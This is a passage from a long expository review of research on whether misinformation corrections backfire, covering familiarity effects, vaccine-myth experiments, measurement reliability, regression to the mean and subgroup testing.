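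The reversal is also uncertain. It applies to a few people at one end of a regression line, and the difference between the countries in the message's effect on acceptance of warming narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Rode and colleagues' later analysis of 20 American experiments found no reversal among conservatives. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether expecting a manufactured consensus is rational.

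### Scrutiny and predictable change

In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the independent scholar who re-examined the failed prophecy) defended people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Close examination can uncover real flaws, and a person who finds several in the opposing studies has good reason to discount them. But people who know they have checked only one side closely should expect to have missed similar flaws on the other, and should be less confident as a result. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, also argues that polarisation need not come from individual irrationality, but accepts that the resulting echo chambers often cause problems for groups.

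Kevin Dorst, another philosopher, argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that standard Bayesian explanations overlook how often people's political views change in predictable ways. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because a person's current belief should already equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. A student who is sure that university will make her more liberal should therefore be more liberal already.

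Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that a predictable change in belief can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response isn't obvious. For example, someone trying to complete a word from a few letters knows a solution exists if they find one, but if they don't, they can't be sure whether there is none or they missed it. Searching a study for flaws is similar, because finding one is clear evidence and finding none is ambiguous. People who search mainly in unwelcome studies could therefore drift toward their own side. Dorst supports the argument with an experiment and with simulations of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The argument requires abandoning some standard Bayesian assumptions, and it explains gradual drift better than a reversal after a single message.

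### Telling reasons from motives

Rational explanations of the boomerang effect depend on what people believe about the source, but those beliefs may be motivated. A conservative might start to distrust climate scientists because their conclusions threaten his politics, and then reason correctly from that distrust. A drop in trust after an unwelcome message does not show whether the distrust is motivated, because it is also reasonable to trust a source less when it says something that seems unlikely.

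The models are also so flexible that, with freely chosen assumptions, they could fit almost any reaction after the fact. Jern and colleagues, for example, offer two different explanations of the same death penalty results. Such explanations become testable if researchers measure people's assumptions before giving them the evidence. They could ask how likely the company would be to deny polluting if it had polluted and if it had not. Belief that the company polluted should rise after a denial only among people who said a denial was more likely if it had polluted than if it had not.

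Another test is how the resident would respond to no denial. If a denial raises their belief in pollution from 0.60 to 0.70, learning that the company has not denied it must lower their belief from 0.60, to about 0.47 with the figures above. Someone who becomes more convinced in both cases is breaking the rules of probability, whatever they assume about the company. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

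Researchers can also vary people's motives while keeping their information the same, which helps because political opponents usually differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe. Kim's experiment on health reform came close to this. Its writing tasks changed how hostile people felt but told them nothing new about health costs, so a purely Bayesian account has trouble explaining why hostility stopped some Republicans from moving toward the evidence. But hostility did not make them move away from it, whereas people in the stick game moved away from the evidence even though they had nothing to defend.

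## Does repeating a false claim to correct it strengthen it?

Health agencies often publish leaflets that list myths about a vaccine next to the facts. Some psychologists have warned that these leaflets can cause familiarity backfire, because readers may later recognise a myth but forget the correction. This does not require anger, distrust or a threatened identity, so in principle it could happen to anyone who reads a correction.

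### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, trace it to a 1945 study of wartime rumours, in which repetition was the strongest predictor of belief. Later experiments found it with trivia and advertisements.

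Schwarz and colleagues explain that a familiar statement is easy to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Other things that make a statement easier to process have the same effect. People were more likely to believe that Osorno is a city in Chile when the sentence appeared in dark blue, which was easier to read against the background than light blue. Repetition can also make an opinion seem popular. In one experiment, people who read the same statement several times thought more people agreed with it, even though it always came from the same person.

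The effect also occurs with real news. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* reanalyses three American surveys with 8,730 participants and finds that people rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate. The increase was largest among people over 60, especially for false headlines.

### What a backfire would require

The illusory truth effect is well established, but it concerns claims that people encounter without a correction. A correction repeats the claim and also labels it false. The claim's familiarity comes to mind automatically and lasts, whereas the memory that it was labeled false takes more effort to recall and fades sooner.

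Suppose that people who have never heard a claim rate their belief in it at 5.0 out of 10 (all figures here are invented). Reading the claim in a correction adds 0.5 through familiarity, and remembering the correction subtracts 2.0, so belief on the first day is 3.5. If the memory subtracts only 0.6 a week later, belief is back to 4.9. The correction has lost almost all its benefit but has not backfired. It would backfire only if the memory subtracted less than 0.5, which would raise belief above 5.0. A test for backfire therefore needs a group that saw neither the claim nor the correction.

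In an influential early experiment, reported in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed younger and older adults statements such as "Shark cartilage is good for your arthritis" and told them whether each was true or false. Participants saw each statement either once or three times. Three days later, older adults called 29% of the false statements true if they had seen them once and 40% if they had seen them three times. Among younger adults, repetition reduced the errors. The experiment had no comparison group that had not read the statements. Someone guessing about an unfamiliar remedy might call the claim true half the time, so even 40% could be an improvement on having read nothing.

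### The flu-vaccine flyer

Much of the advice against repeating myths is based on an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which Schwarz and colleagues describe in their 2007 chapter. Some participants read a flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that listed facts and myths about flu vaccination. Others read a version with only the facts, and a control group read nothing.

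Immediately after reading the full flyer, participants mistook 4% of the myths for facts and 3% of the facts for myths. Among those tested after 30 minutes, the figures were 15% and 2%. Those tested later therefore accepted more myths without rejecting more facts, as the familiarity account predicts. But the chapter doesn't report how many of the myths the control group believed. Without that figure, we can tell that people forgot part of the correction, but not whether the flyer left them believing more myths than before.

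The better evidence of a boomerang effect concerns attitudes and intentions. After 30 minutes, people who had read the full flyer had less favourable attitudes to flu vaccination than the control group and were less inclined to get vaccinated. People who had read only the facts were more favourable than the control group. The chapter doesn't report the size of these differences. A trial registration that appears to describe the study, copied on the website Syfrah, gives a target of 175 people aged 18 to 26. With at least five groups, each would have had about 35 people at most.

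Other writers exaggerated the finding. A 2007 newspaper story in the Sun Journal reported that older people who read the flyer misremembered 28% of the false statements as true within 30 minutes and 40% after three days. These figures match the experiment on health products, not the flyer study. Participants in the flyer study still classified 85% of the myths correctly after 30 minutes, but *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a 2016 paper on building support for childhood vaccination, says that most people struggled to tell the flyer's myths from its facts by then.

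In 2013, Cameron and colleagues tested the same flyer against other formats, measuring people's knowledge beforehand and a week later. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, every format reduced misconceptions, but the mixture of myths and facts did best and the facts-only format did worst. The flyer study, which had a much shorter delay, would predict the reverse.

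### Myths and facts about childhood vaccines

Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) published the strongest evidence for familiarity backfire in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They randomly assigned 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples to four groups of about 30. One group read a booklet that paired ten vaccine myths with facts, one saw charts comparing the risks of diseases and vaccines, and one saw photographs of unvaccinated children with measles, mumps or rubella. The control group read unrelated advice about medical care. Participants answered three questions immediately afterwards and again a week later, one each on belief that vaccines cause autism, belief in serious side effects, and willingness to vaccinate a future child.

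After a week, students who had read the myths and facts scored 0.80 points higher than the control group on the 5-point autism question and were 0.97 points more hesitant about vaccinating on a 6-point scale. Their belief in side effects had risen by 0.70 points since the first test, but the paper does not report it as higher than the control group's, so this may only be the correction wearing off. Students who saw the photographs did worse on this question, scoring 2.17 points higher than the control group. Familiarity backfire cannot explain that result, because the photographs came with no list of myths.

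The first two results do come from comparisons with a control group, but they are surprisingly large. Each is close to one standard deviation, about ten times the usual persuasive effect Coppock reports. The familiarity account also predicts that hesitancy would grow over the week as students forgot the corrections, but it did not grow significantly in the group that read the myths and facts. Pluviano and colleagues also asked about vaccines before the experiment but did not use those answers in their analysis. In a second study of 60 parents in 2019, they again found stronger misconceptions after myths and facts.

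The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Caitlin Sharkey and Briony Swire-Thompson repeated the 2017 design with 380 people in the United Kingdom in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023). They used the original materials and added a fifth group, which read the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without any facts. This correction should be the most likely to backfire because it gives readers little to remember except the myth. The researchers asked seven questions about each outcome, since single questions are less reliable, and also measured beliefs before the correction.

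No group, including the one given a bare list of myths, had stronger misconceptions than the control group, either straight after reading or a week later. The myths and facts format at first reduced concern about side effects and belief in a link between vaccines and autism. A week later, the differences from the control group no longer met the study's threshold for significance, but misconceptions were still below their starting level. None of the formats made people more willing to vaccinate. Misconceptions also fell in the control group, which had read nothing about vaccines, so comparing people only with their own earlier answers would have made every format look more effective than it was.

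The researchers also found no backfire among parents or among the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines and cared most about the issue. They suggest that the 2017 result was a false positive, or that public argument over vaccination in Italy had made the Italian students defensive. The new questions do not explain the difference, because an analysis using only the three original questions found no backfire either. The disagreement remains partly unexplained, since chance would rarely produce differences as large as those in 2017. Still, the 2023 study had more than twice as many people in each group, and its result matches that of the 2013 test of the flu flyer.

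### Claims that people have never heard

Familiarity backfire should be most likely when a correction introduces people to a claim they have never heard, because the first encounter adds the most familiarity. Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (2020). From 48 claims, they chose six true and six false ones that were unfamiliar to a separate group of raters, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

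Some participants saw only a fact-check of each claim, which repeated it with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" and no explanation. A week later, they rated their agreement with statements that would follow from the claim but did not repeat it. Then they rated the claim itself. Both scales ran from 0 to 10. The table compares them with people who had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks:

| Experiment | Reasoning in line with false claims: saw nothing → saw fact-check | Direct belief in false claims: saw nothing → saw fact-check |
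|---|---|---|
| First (371 people) | 5.06 → 5.40 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Second (939 people) | 5.01 → 4.99 | 4.29 → 3.99 |
| Third (408 people), easy memory task | 5.11 → 4.74 | 4.52 → 4.02 |
| Third, hard memory task | 5.11 → 5.08 | 4.52 → 4.16 |

The first experiment found a small backfire in reasoning (p = 0.022) but none in direct belief. The second experiment repeated the conditions with more people, and the backfire disappeared. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each fact-check. Hard patterns took up attention that participants might have used to remember the correction, and the fact-checks had no detectable effect on belief or reasoning. With easy patterns, the fact-checks reduced both. Across the three experiments, the results for reasoning were about nine times more probable if the fact-checks had no effect than if they had one.

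The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the people who saw nothing separately. Between 16% and 32% of the others also dropped out during the week. If the more careful participants came back, the fact-checks would look more effective than they were. A large hidden backfire still seems unlikely, since the results were close to zero or favourable in both later experiments. Prike and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing the earlier finding that denying an unmentioned detail can backfire.

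In the second experiment, people who had read the false claims without any fact-check rated them 5.06 a week later, compared with 4.29 among people who had seen nothing, an example of the illusory truth effect. People who had seen only the fact-checks rated the false claims 2.37 on the same day and 3.99 a week later, so most of the benefit had faded. Confirmations of true claims lasted much better, with ratings of 5.56 on the same day and 5.71 a week later. Familiarity makes a claim more believable even if people forget the fact-check, so it reinforces confirmations but weakens corrections. Wack and colleagues found the same difference between true and false posts about the Olympics.

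### How the advice changed

Schwarz and colleagues concluded in 2007 that it would usually be "safer to refrain from any reiteration of the myths". Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) brought this advice to a wider audience in *The Debunking Handbook*, a free guide for communicators. They described the flyer study, said the effect was real and told readers that, ideally, they should "avoid mentioning the myth altogether". They cited the 2005 paper on health products as the source for the flyer study. *Misinformation and Its Correction*, a 2012 review by Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, also advised against repeating myths.

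By 2017, Lewandowsky's own research had begun to contradict the handbook. In one study, Swire-Thompson, Lewandowsky and Ecker corrected real-world myths with brief or detailed explanations and tested young and older adults after delays of up to three weeks. Belief fell in every condition, even though participants saw each myth three times. In *Claiming that Listerine alleviates cold symptoms is false*, a blog post from that June, Lewandowsky argued that corrections might still backfire when people are distracted, for example when listening to the radio while driving. He also cited an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in which people rated false headlines they had already seen with a warning as more accurate than new false headlines. He therefore kept the advice to avoid repeating myths, as a precaution.

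Pennycook's result is evidence that a brief warning may be too weak to offset familiarity. The warning said only that fact-checkers disputed the headline, without giving a reason to disbelieve it. The dot-pattern experiment later tested the concern about distraction. Distraction removed the benefit of the fact-checks but did not make them harmful.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reversed the advice. The 22 authors rated a list of findings and recommendations for confidence and importance, and kept those that a majority rated highly (*Under the Hood of The Debunking Handbook 2020*). They agreed that familiarity backfire "is not a robust phenomenon". The recommendation they considered most important was that fear of a backfire should not stop people from making corrections.

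The new edition tells communicators to state the myth once, directly before correcting it. One mention can help because readers need to notice that the myth and the facts conflict. In a 2017 experiment by Ecker and colleagues, corrections that repeated the false claim reduced its influence more than corrections that left it out. The handbook recommends a sequence of four steps, which it illustrates with climate change:

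1. **Fact:** Measurements show that humans are causing global warming.
2. **Myth:** Warn readers that a myth is coming, then state it: the climate has always changed naturally, so the present change must be natural too.
3. **Fallacy:** Explain the mistake. It is like finding a murder victim and concluding that the death was natural because people have died naturally before.
4. **Fact:** Repeat what is true, with the evidence that greenhouse gases are trapping heat.

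The handbook still advises against repeating a myth more than necessary, since repetition makes claims seem truer. It also advises against correcting harmless myths that hardly anyone has heard, because that wastes effort and gives them attention. A correction can also let an opponent set the terms of a debate. People may believe an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax", but those who dislike taxes will now think of climate policy as a tax.

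## How much of the evidence is measurement error?

The backfires over Iraq's weapons disappeared when researchers simplified the question, so other apparent boomerangs may also come from the way researchers measure belief.

An answer on a survey scale reflects what a person believes, but also some error, because people misread statements, click the wrong number or hesitate between a 6 and a 7. To estimate this error, researchers ask the same people the same question twice, with nothing in between that should change their minds, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers. This correlation is called test-retest reliability. A value of 1 means that the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means that they don't predict them at all. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a common rule that a single question should reach at least 0.70. Few studies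 of misinformation had reported reliability, so nobody could tell how many of their questions met this standard.

### Extreme answers that drift back

Poor reliability can produce a boomerang on paper through regression to the mean. Suppose that people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, that the average is 5, and that a correction truly lowers everyone's belief by 1 point. If the average and the spread of answers would otherwise stay the same, then:

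expected second answer = 5 + reliability × (first answer − 5) − 1

For someone who first answered 1, a reliability of 0.40 gives 5 + 0.40 × (−4) − 1 = 2.4. This person seems to believe the claim more after the correction, although the correction worked. With a reliability of 0.85 the expected answer is 0.6, which correctly shows a fall. The table adds people who started at the average and near the top:

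| First answer | Expected second answer, reliability 0.40 | Expected second answer, reliability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The drift happens because some of the people who answered 1 hold a less extreme view and happened to choose a low number the first time. High answers drift down for the same reason, so with the unreliable question, someone who started at 9 seems to have dropped 3.4 points, more than three times the true effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues simulated 30 people's answers at these two reliabilities and lowered everyone's second answer by 2.5 points. With the unreliable question, people who had started with little belief were more likely to end up higher than they began.

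Regression to the mean therefore creates false boomerangs mainly among people who already doubted the claim. Among people who believed it, where worldview backfire is supposed to happen, the same drift makes corrections look more effective than they are. In a 2015 experiment on vaccine attitudes, the psychologist Zachary Horne and colleagues randomly assigned 315 adults to read a correction of the autism myth, information about the risks of disease, or an unrelated text. Attitudes improved most among the people who were least favourable to vaccines, while those who were most favourable became less so. Horne and colleagues attributed the decline to regression to the mean, which would also have exaggerated the improvement.

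A control group accounts for regression to the mean, because its extreme answers also drift back toward the average. Regression therefore cannot explain the backfires Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010, since they measured belief once and compared students randomly assigned to read different versions of a story. But chance could still have put more believers in one small group than in the other, and nobody can check this without earlier answers.

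### Backfires on single questions

The 2020 review covered 31 studies with 72 measures of belief, and found that backfires were much more common when researchers had measured belief with a single question. Backfires appeared on 13 of the 35 single-question measures (37%) and 3 of the 37 longer measures (8%). Single questions therefore accounted for 81% of all the backfires, including every familiarity backfire and 70% of the worldview backfires.

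Longer measures are usually more reliable because errors in different answers partly cancel out. If each of k questions has a reliability of r, and they all measure the same belief with unrelated errors, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average:

combined reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Seven questions with a reliability of only 0.40 each would together reach 2.8/3.4, or about 0.82.

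Researchers can disagree about whether several questions measure the same belief. Horne and colleagues combined five questions about vaccines into one score, and people's answers to the five agreed closely. Another team later reanalysed the data one question at a time because they thought the questions measured different things.

The comparison between 37% and 8% suggests, but does not prove, that error caused the backfires. The number of questions is only a proxy for reliability, which the studies rarely measured. Some studies contributed several measures, so the 72 measures are not independent, and researchers who wrote longer questionnaires may also have run better experiments in other ways. Hart and Nisbet's boomerang among Republicans came from a score that combined three statements, so the single-question explanation does not apply to it.

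### Searching through subgroups

Hart and Nisbet's result depends instead on dividing the sample by party. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A message that does nothing therefore has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant boomerang in any one test. If researchers run 20 independent tests of such a message, the chance of at least one significant boomerang is:

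1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

This figure is a rough upper limit for most real studies. Subgroups overlap, since most conservatives are also Republicans, and overlapping tests are less likely than independent ones to produce at least one false boomerang. A correction that works also makes false boomerangs rarer. If it moves everyone's belief toward the evidence by a tenth of a standard deviation, and each test compares two groups of 50, the chance of at least one false boomerang across 20 tests falls to about 13%.

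Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that worldview backfires have appeared almost exclusively in subgroups, and that the subgroup changes from study to study. In Hart and Nisbet's study it was Republicans, and in the death panel experiment it was Palin's politically knowledgeable admirers. Other researchers have reported backfires among people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, people worried about side effects, and right-wing participants who had paid attention. The outcomes also varied, and included agreement with a claim, intentions, and the inferences people drew from a story.

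All of these subgroups contain people with some reason to resist the message, and the theory of entrenchment predicts backfire among such people. But the theory does not specify whether party, ideology, interest, knowledge or earlier belief should matter most, so researchers can test each one. Repeating an experiment on the same subgroup is therefore more informative than testing a new one. In Nyhan and Reifler's 2015 experiment on the flu vaccine, people worried about side effects became less willing to be vaccinated after a correction. The political scientist Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same methods and questions and found no backfire.

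Researchers can limit the problem by naming the subgroup before they collect data. The 2020 review recommends this, and also recommends labeling any subgroup noticed afterwards as exploratory, as Nyhan and Reifler did in 2010.

### How many people move the wrong way anyway?

Some researchers report the percentage of people whose beliefs moved away from a message. This percentage means little without the percentage who would have moved in the same direction without seeing it. In 2022, Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured both in two experiments with 388 and 532 American adults.

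Participants rated 21 false and 21 true claims. In the correction group, each false claim came with a passage of about 60 words that repeated the claim, called it false and explained why, citing a reputable source. The control group only rated the claims. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random in the second experiment, but in the first they recruited the groups at different times. They counted someone as moving the wrong way on a claim if their belief in it rose by at least two points out of ten, because a one-point rise could come from hesitating between two numbers.

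In the first experiment, belief in the average false claim rose for 12.65% of corrected people and 24.03% of the control group. In the second, the figures were 14.05% and 24.82%. (The paper appears to swap the groups when reporting the second experiment, since it gives the control group the lower figure but describes that group's rate as significantly higher.) Compared with the control group, corrections roughly halved the share of people whose belief rose, but someone who looked only at the corrected participants could report that corrections backfire for about one person in eight.

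Belief rose in the control group partly because of error and partly because rating a false claim had made it familiar. The group's average belief rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the three weeks. The researchers therefore also compared corrected people's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, which people gave before the survey had repeated any claims. Corrected people's ratings were still about 1.2 standard deviations lower. That difference is much larger than the effects in earlier sections, partly because it uses each person's average over 21 claims, and such averages vary much less than answers about one claim.

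The share of corrected people who moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 34% depending on the claim. The researchers estimated each question's reliability from the control group's two sets of answers. Reliability correlated with the share who moved the wrong way at −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so claims with less consistent answers tended to have more apparent backfires. Both experiments used the same 21 claims, a small number for estimating a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to −0.8.

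Some correlation between erratic answers and individual reversals is almost inevitable, because the more answers fluctuate, the more of them will rise. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that a count of individual reversals mostly reflects how erratic the answers are, but it does not prove that published differences between a correction group and a control group are errors.

The researchers also tested the explanations that backfire theorists would give. Reversals were no more common for claims that people considered important, for themselves or for society, or for claims they had believed strongly. In the second experiment, reversals were more common for claims with low initial belief, which fits regression to the mean and contradicts worldview backfire.

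Unfamiliar claims had more reversals, as did claims that gained more belief from repetition in the control group. But people also answered inconsistently about those claims, and most of the connection disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. Beyond what reliability explained, unfamiliarity accounted for another 7% of the variation between claims in the second experiment and nothing detectable in the first. With only 21 claims, the analysis could not separate the effects of unfamiliarity and reliability well.

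Low reliability does not always mean that the question is bad. One of the claims was that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mainly made of meat. Few Americans have an opinion about this, so many probably guessed both times they were asked. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest asking several questions about the same belief and asking people how settled their view is. If someone's answers agree with one another in each session but change over three weeks, the belief itself has probably changed.

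Marmite was also the only claim that people rated significantly higher after a correction than the control group had rated it at first. This happened only in the second experiment, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests. With 21 claims in each of two experiments, about one such result would be expected by chance even if the corrections had no effect.

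### Two recent counts of reversals

Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, report that fact-checks strengthened false beliefs in an experiment with 45 Austrian students. The students rated three claims, about 5G phone networks, trees in cities, and vaccines, from 0 to 10 before and after one of three tasks. Some read a fact-check, some compared how people with different perspectives would see the claim, and a control group listed their own arguments for and against it. After a fact-check, 39.3% of answers moved away from the truth, compared with 13.6% after comparing perspectives.

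The figure in the control group was 25.9%, so the fact-checks account for at most about 13 points of the 39.3%. A 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 30 points. This interval is too narrow, because most students gave several answers and the calculation treats each answer as if it came from a different person.

A larger problem is that Müller and Holzinger may have scored the vaccine claim backwards. Their results treat the claim as true, so they count a lower rating as a move away from the truth. But the claim in their appendix is "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", which is false, and the fact-check explained why. If students rated that statement, the average fall of 1.42 points after the fact-check was a successful correction. Reversing the sign for this claim changes the average effect of the fact-checks over all three claims from −0.39 to +0.57,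 and the control group's average from −0.14 to about zero.

This would also explain a result that surprised Müller and Holzinger. Fact-checks seemed to do the most harm to students with the most trust in institutions, who should have been the most ready to accept that vaccines do not change DNA.

The claim that urban trees "significantly" reduce local air pollution has a similar problem. Müller and Holzinger scored it as true, but students read in the fact-check that the effect is usually a few percentage points and that trees can make the air worse in narrow streets. A student who then lowered their rating was following the fact-check. Ratings fell by 0.68 points after the fact-check and by 0.53 in the control group, so there was little difference to explain. On the 5G claim, which is plainly false, students moved 1.00 point toward the truth after the fact-check, compared with 0.32 in the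 control group.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, studied opinions about policy instead of facts. They asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defence spending from 1 to 8, before and after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot argued for lower spending, another argued for higher spending, and a neutral one asked balanced questions. The researchers concluded that about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. They also concluded that such reversals may be more common than studies of corrections suggest.

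Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 raised their preferred spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −13 to 30. Among liberals, 7 of the 62 who talked to the chatbot arguing for higher spending lowered their preferred spending, compared with 9 of the 68 who talked to the neutral one.

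The figure of over half comes from 32 of the 62 liberals. Their ratings stayed the same, but Wise and colleagues counted them as cases of backfire because they argued with the chatbot and restated their opposition. Many had started at or near the bottom of the scale, so they might have become somewhat more opposed without their ratings showing it. But people who argue fiercely may have been just as opposed beforehand, and the conversations alone cannot show that the chatbot increased their opposition.

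The transcripts also show ordinary error at work. One moderate agreed with the case for cuts and then chose a higher number, apparently by accident. The table sets the reversals in these studies beside those in their control groups:

| Study | Message | Moved away after the message | Moved the same way in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, first experiment | Corrections of 21 false claims | 13% | 24% |
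| Swire-Thompson and colleagues, second experiment | The same corrections | 14% | 25% |
| Müller and Holzinger, as scored in the paper | Fact-checks of three claims | 39% | 26% |
| Wise and colleagues, conservatives | Chatbot arguing for lower spending | 34% | 26% |
| Wise and colleagues, liberals | Chatbot arguing for higher spending | 11% | 13% |

### Could error hide real boomerangs?

Defenders of the boomerang effect can reply that a noisy measure is as likely to conceal a real reversal as to invent one. Random error does not favour either side when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, but it makes the difference between them harder to see. It adds to the spread of answers, so an effect looks smaller in standard deviations:

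observed effect = true effect × √reliability

A true boomerang effect of 0.30 standard deviations would appear as 0.28 if the question measuring belief had a reliability of 0.85, and as 0.19 if it had a reliability of 0.40. A study using the less reliable question would need about twice as many participants to detect the effect, so some studies may have missed a backfire because they measured belief poorly.

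There is evidence that the way studies measure belief affects their results. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz of attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It combined 273 estimates from 56 groups of participants and found a modest average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Studies that used longer questionnaires tended to find larger effects than those that used a single question.

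Persuasion effects were larger when measurement was better. The 2020 review found far fewer boomerangs with longer questionnaires, the opposite of what we would expect if poor questions had mainly been hiding them. Stasielowicz warned that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking. Some may have done so, but many of the studies were small, and with 273 estimates, several would show a boomerang by chance even if every intervention worked a little.

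Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite the statisticians Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman, who argued that a backfire isn't especially solid just because it reaches significance despite a noisy question. With 50 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate exaggerates it at least fourfold, and a few point in the wrong direction.

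Longer questionnaires do not remove errors that push everyone the same way. People who guess an experiment's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want, and in one memory study that the review describes, virtually all participants guessed correctly. In a test of a correction, giving the expected answer would usually exaggerate persuasion and could hide a small boomerang. Guessing might also have the opposite effect. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a replication in which a message meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour seemed to weaken left-wing participants' intentions to behave that way. It lists guesses about the study's aims as one possible cause and poor measurement of environmental behaviour as another.

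Question wording can also mislead people consistently. A conservative could have responded the same way every time to Nyhan and Reifler's convoluted first statement about Iraq, so the question might have been highly reliable and still measured a belief other than the intended one.

Random error easily explains published backfires in which individual reversals are no more common than in a control group, or in which a subgroup result vanishes when someone repeats the study. It is a poor explanation for the 2017 vaccine booklet experiment, because chance would produce a difference as large as those reported less than once in a thousand experiments.

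## Do averages hide people who move away?

Guess and Coppock, and Wood and Porter, found that people on average move toward the evidence, but a minority could still move away from it. Suppose a correction lowers belief in a false claim by 1 point for 80% of readers and raises it by 1 point for the other 20%. The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, so a researcher who reported only the average would call the correction a success. If a million people read it, though, 200,000 of them would believe the false claim more strongly. A larger experiment would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal this minority.

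### What an experiment cannot observe

To know that a correction moved a particular reader away from the evidence, a researcher would need to compare her belief after reading it with what she would have believed at the same moment without reading it. Only one of these can be observed, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A control group solves this problem for averages, because it shows what readers as a group would have believed without the correction, but it can't show what one person would have believed. Her answer from before the correction is only a rough substitute, since answers also change for other reasons.

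An experiment can still limit how many people a message could have reversed. Suppose that 40% of the control group believe a claim, compared with 30% of those who read a correction. Everybody belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would believe in each case. The table shows two of the many mixtures that fit these results:

| Type of person | Believes without the correction | Believes with the correction | Share if nobody reversed | Share if as many as possible reversed |
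|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes either way | Yes | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected | Yes | No | 10% | 40% |
| Reversed | No | Yes | 0% | 30% |
| Disbelieves either way | No | No | 60% | 30% |

Both mixtures produce 40% belief in the control group and 30% among readers. The correction could therefore have caused anywhere from 0 to 30% of readers to believe the claim. The upper limit is 30% because only 30% of readers believe it.

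The share of people who move away is at most the smaller of two figures: the share of readers who believe the claim and the share of the control group who do not. The minimum is zero, unless belief is more common among readers than in the control group, in which case it is the difference between the two rates of belief.

The 30% extreme is implausible because the correction would have had to change the mind of everyone who would otherwise have believed the claim and persuade half of everyone else that it was true. The experiment alone doesn't rule it out, though, so narrowing the range takes further evidence.

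### Narrowing the range

Results for subgroups can move both ends of the range. Suppose half the participants distrust the agency that issued the correction. In that half, 50% of the control group and 60% of readers believe the claim. In the other half, 30% of the control group and no readers believe it. Overall belief is still 40% in the control group and 30% among readers. But the correction must have reversed at least 10% of the distrustful half, or 5% of all participants. It cannot have reversed anyone in the trusting half, because no reader there believes the claim, so the overall maximum falls to 25%. Researchers need to name such groups in advance, because searching through many of them produces false boomerangs by chance.

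Comparing the whole spread of answers can also reveal reversals that the average hides. If a correction never raises anyone's belief, the share of people above any point on the scale can't be larger among readers than in the control group. So if 12% of readers rate a false claim at 9 or 10, compared with 8% of the control group, and the gap is too large to be chance, some readers have moved up, even if the average has fallen. Finding no such gap doesn't rule out reversals, because people who move down can mask those who move up. The 80% and 20% in the first example would be easy to spot if everyone had started at 5, but almost invisible if they had started all along the scale.

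Similar averages can hide different patterns of belief change. In an experiment reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory. On average, arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size well within chance. But 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, so arguing against the theory produced more large shifts and fewer small ones.

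Researchers can measure each person's belief before and after a correction. If a control group's answers hardly change between the two occasions, each reader's earlier answer is a good estimate of what they would have said without the correction, so a count of people who became more convinced mostly reflects the correction's effect. Researchers can also correct a random half of many claims for each participant and see whether the same people repeatedly become more convinced of the corrected claims. This would identify people prone to reversal, but not someone who reverses on a single cherished belief.

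### Arguments against the causes people care about most

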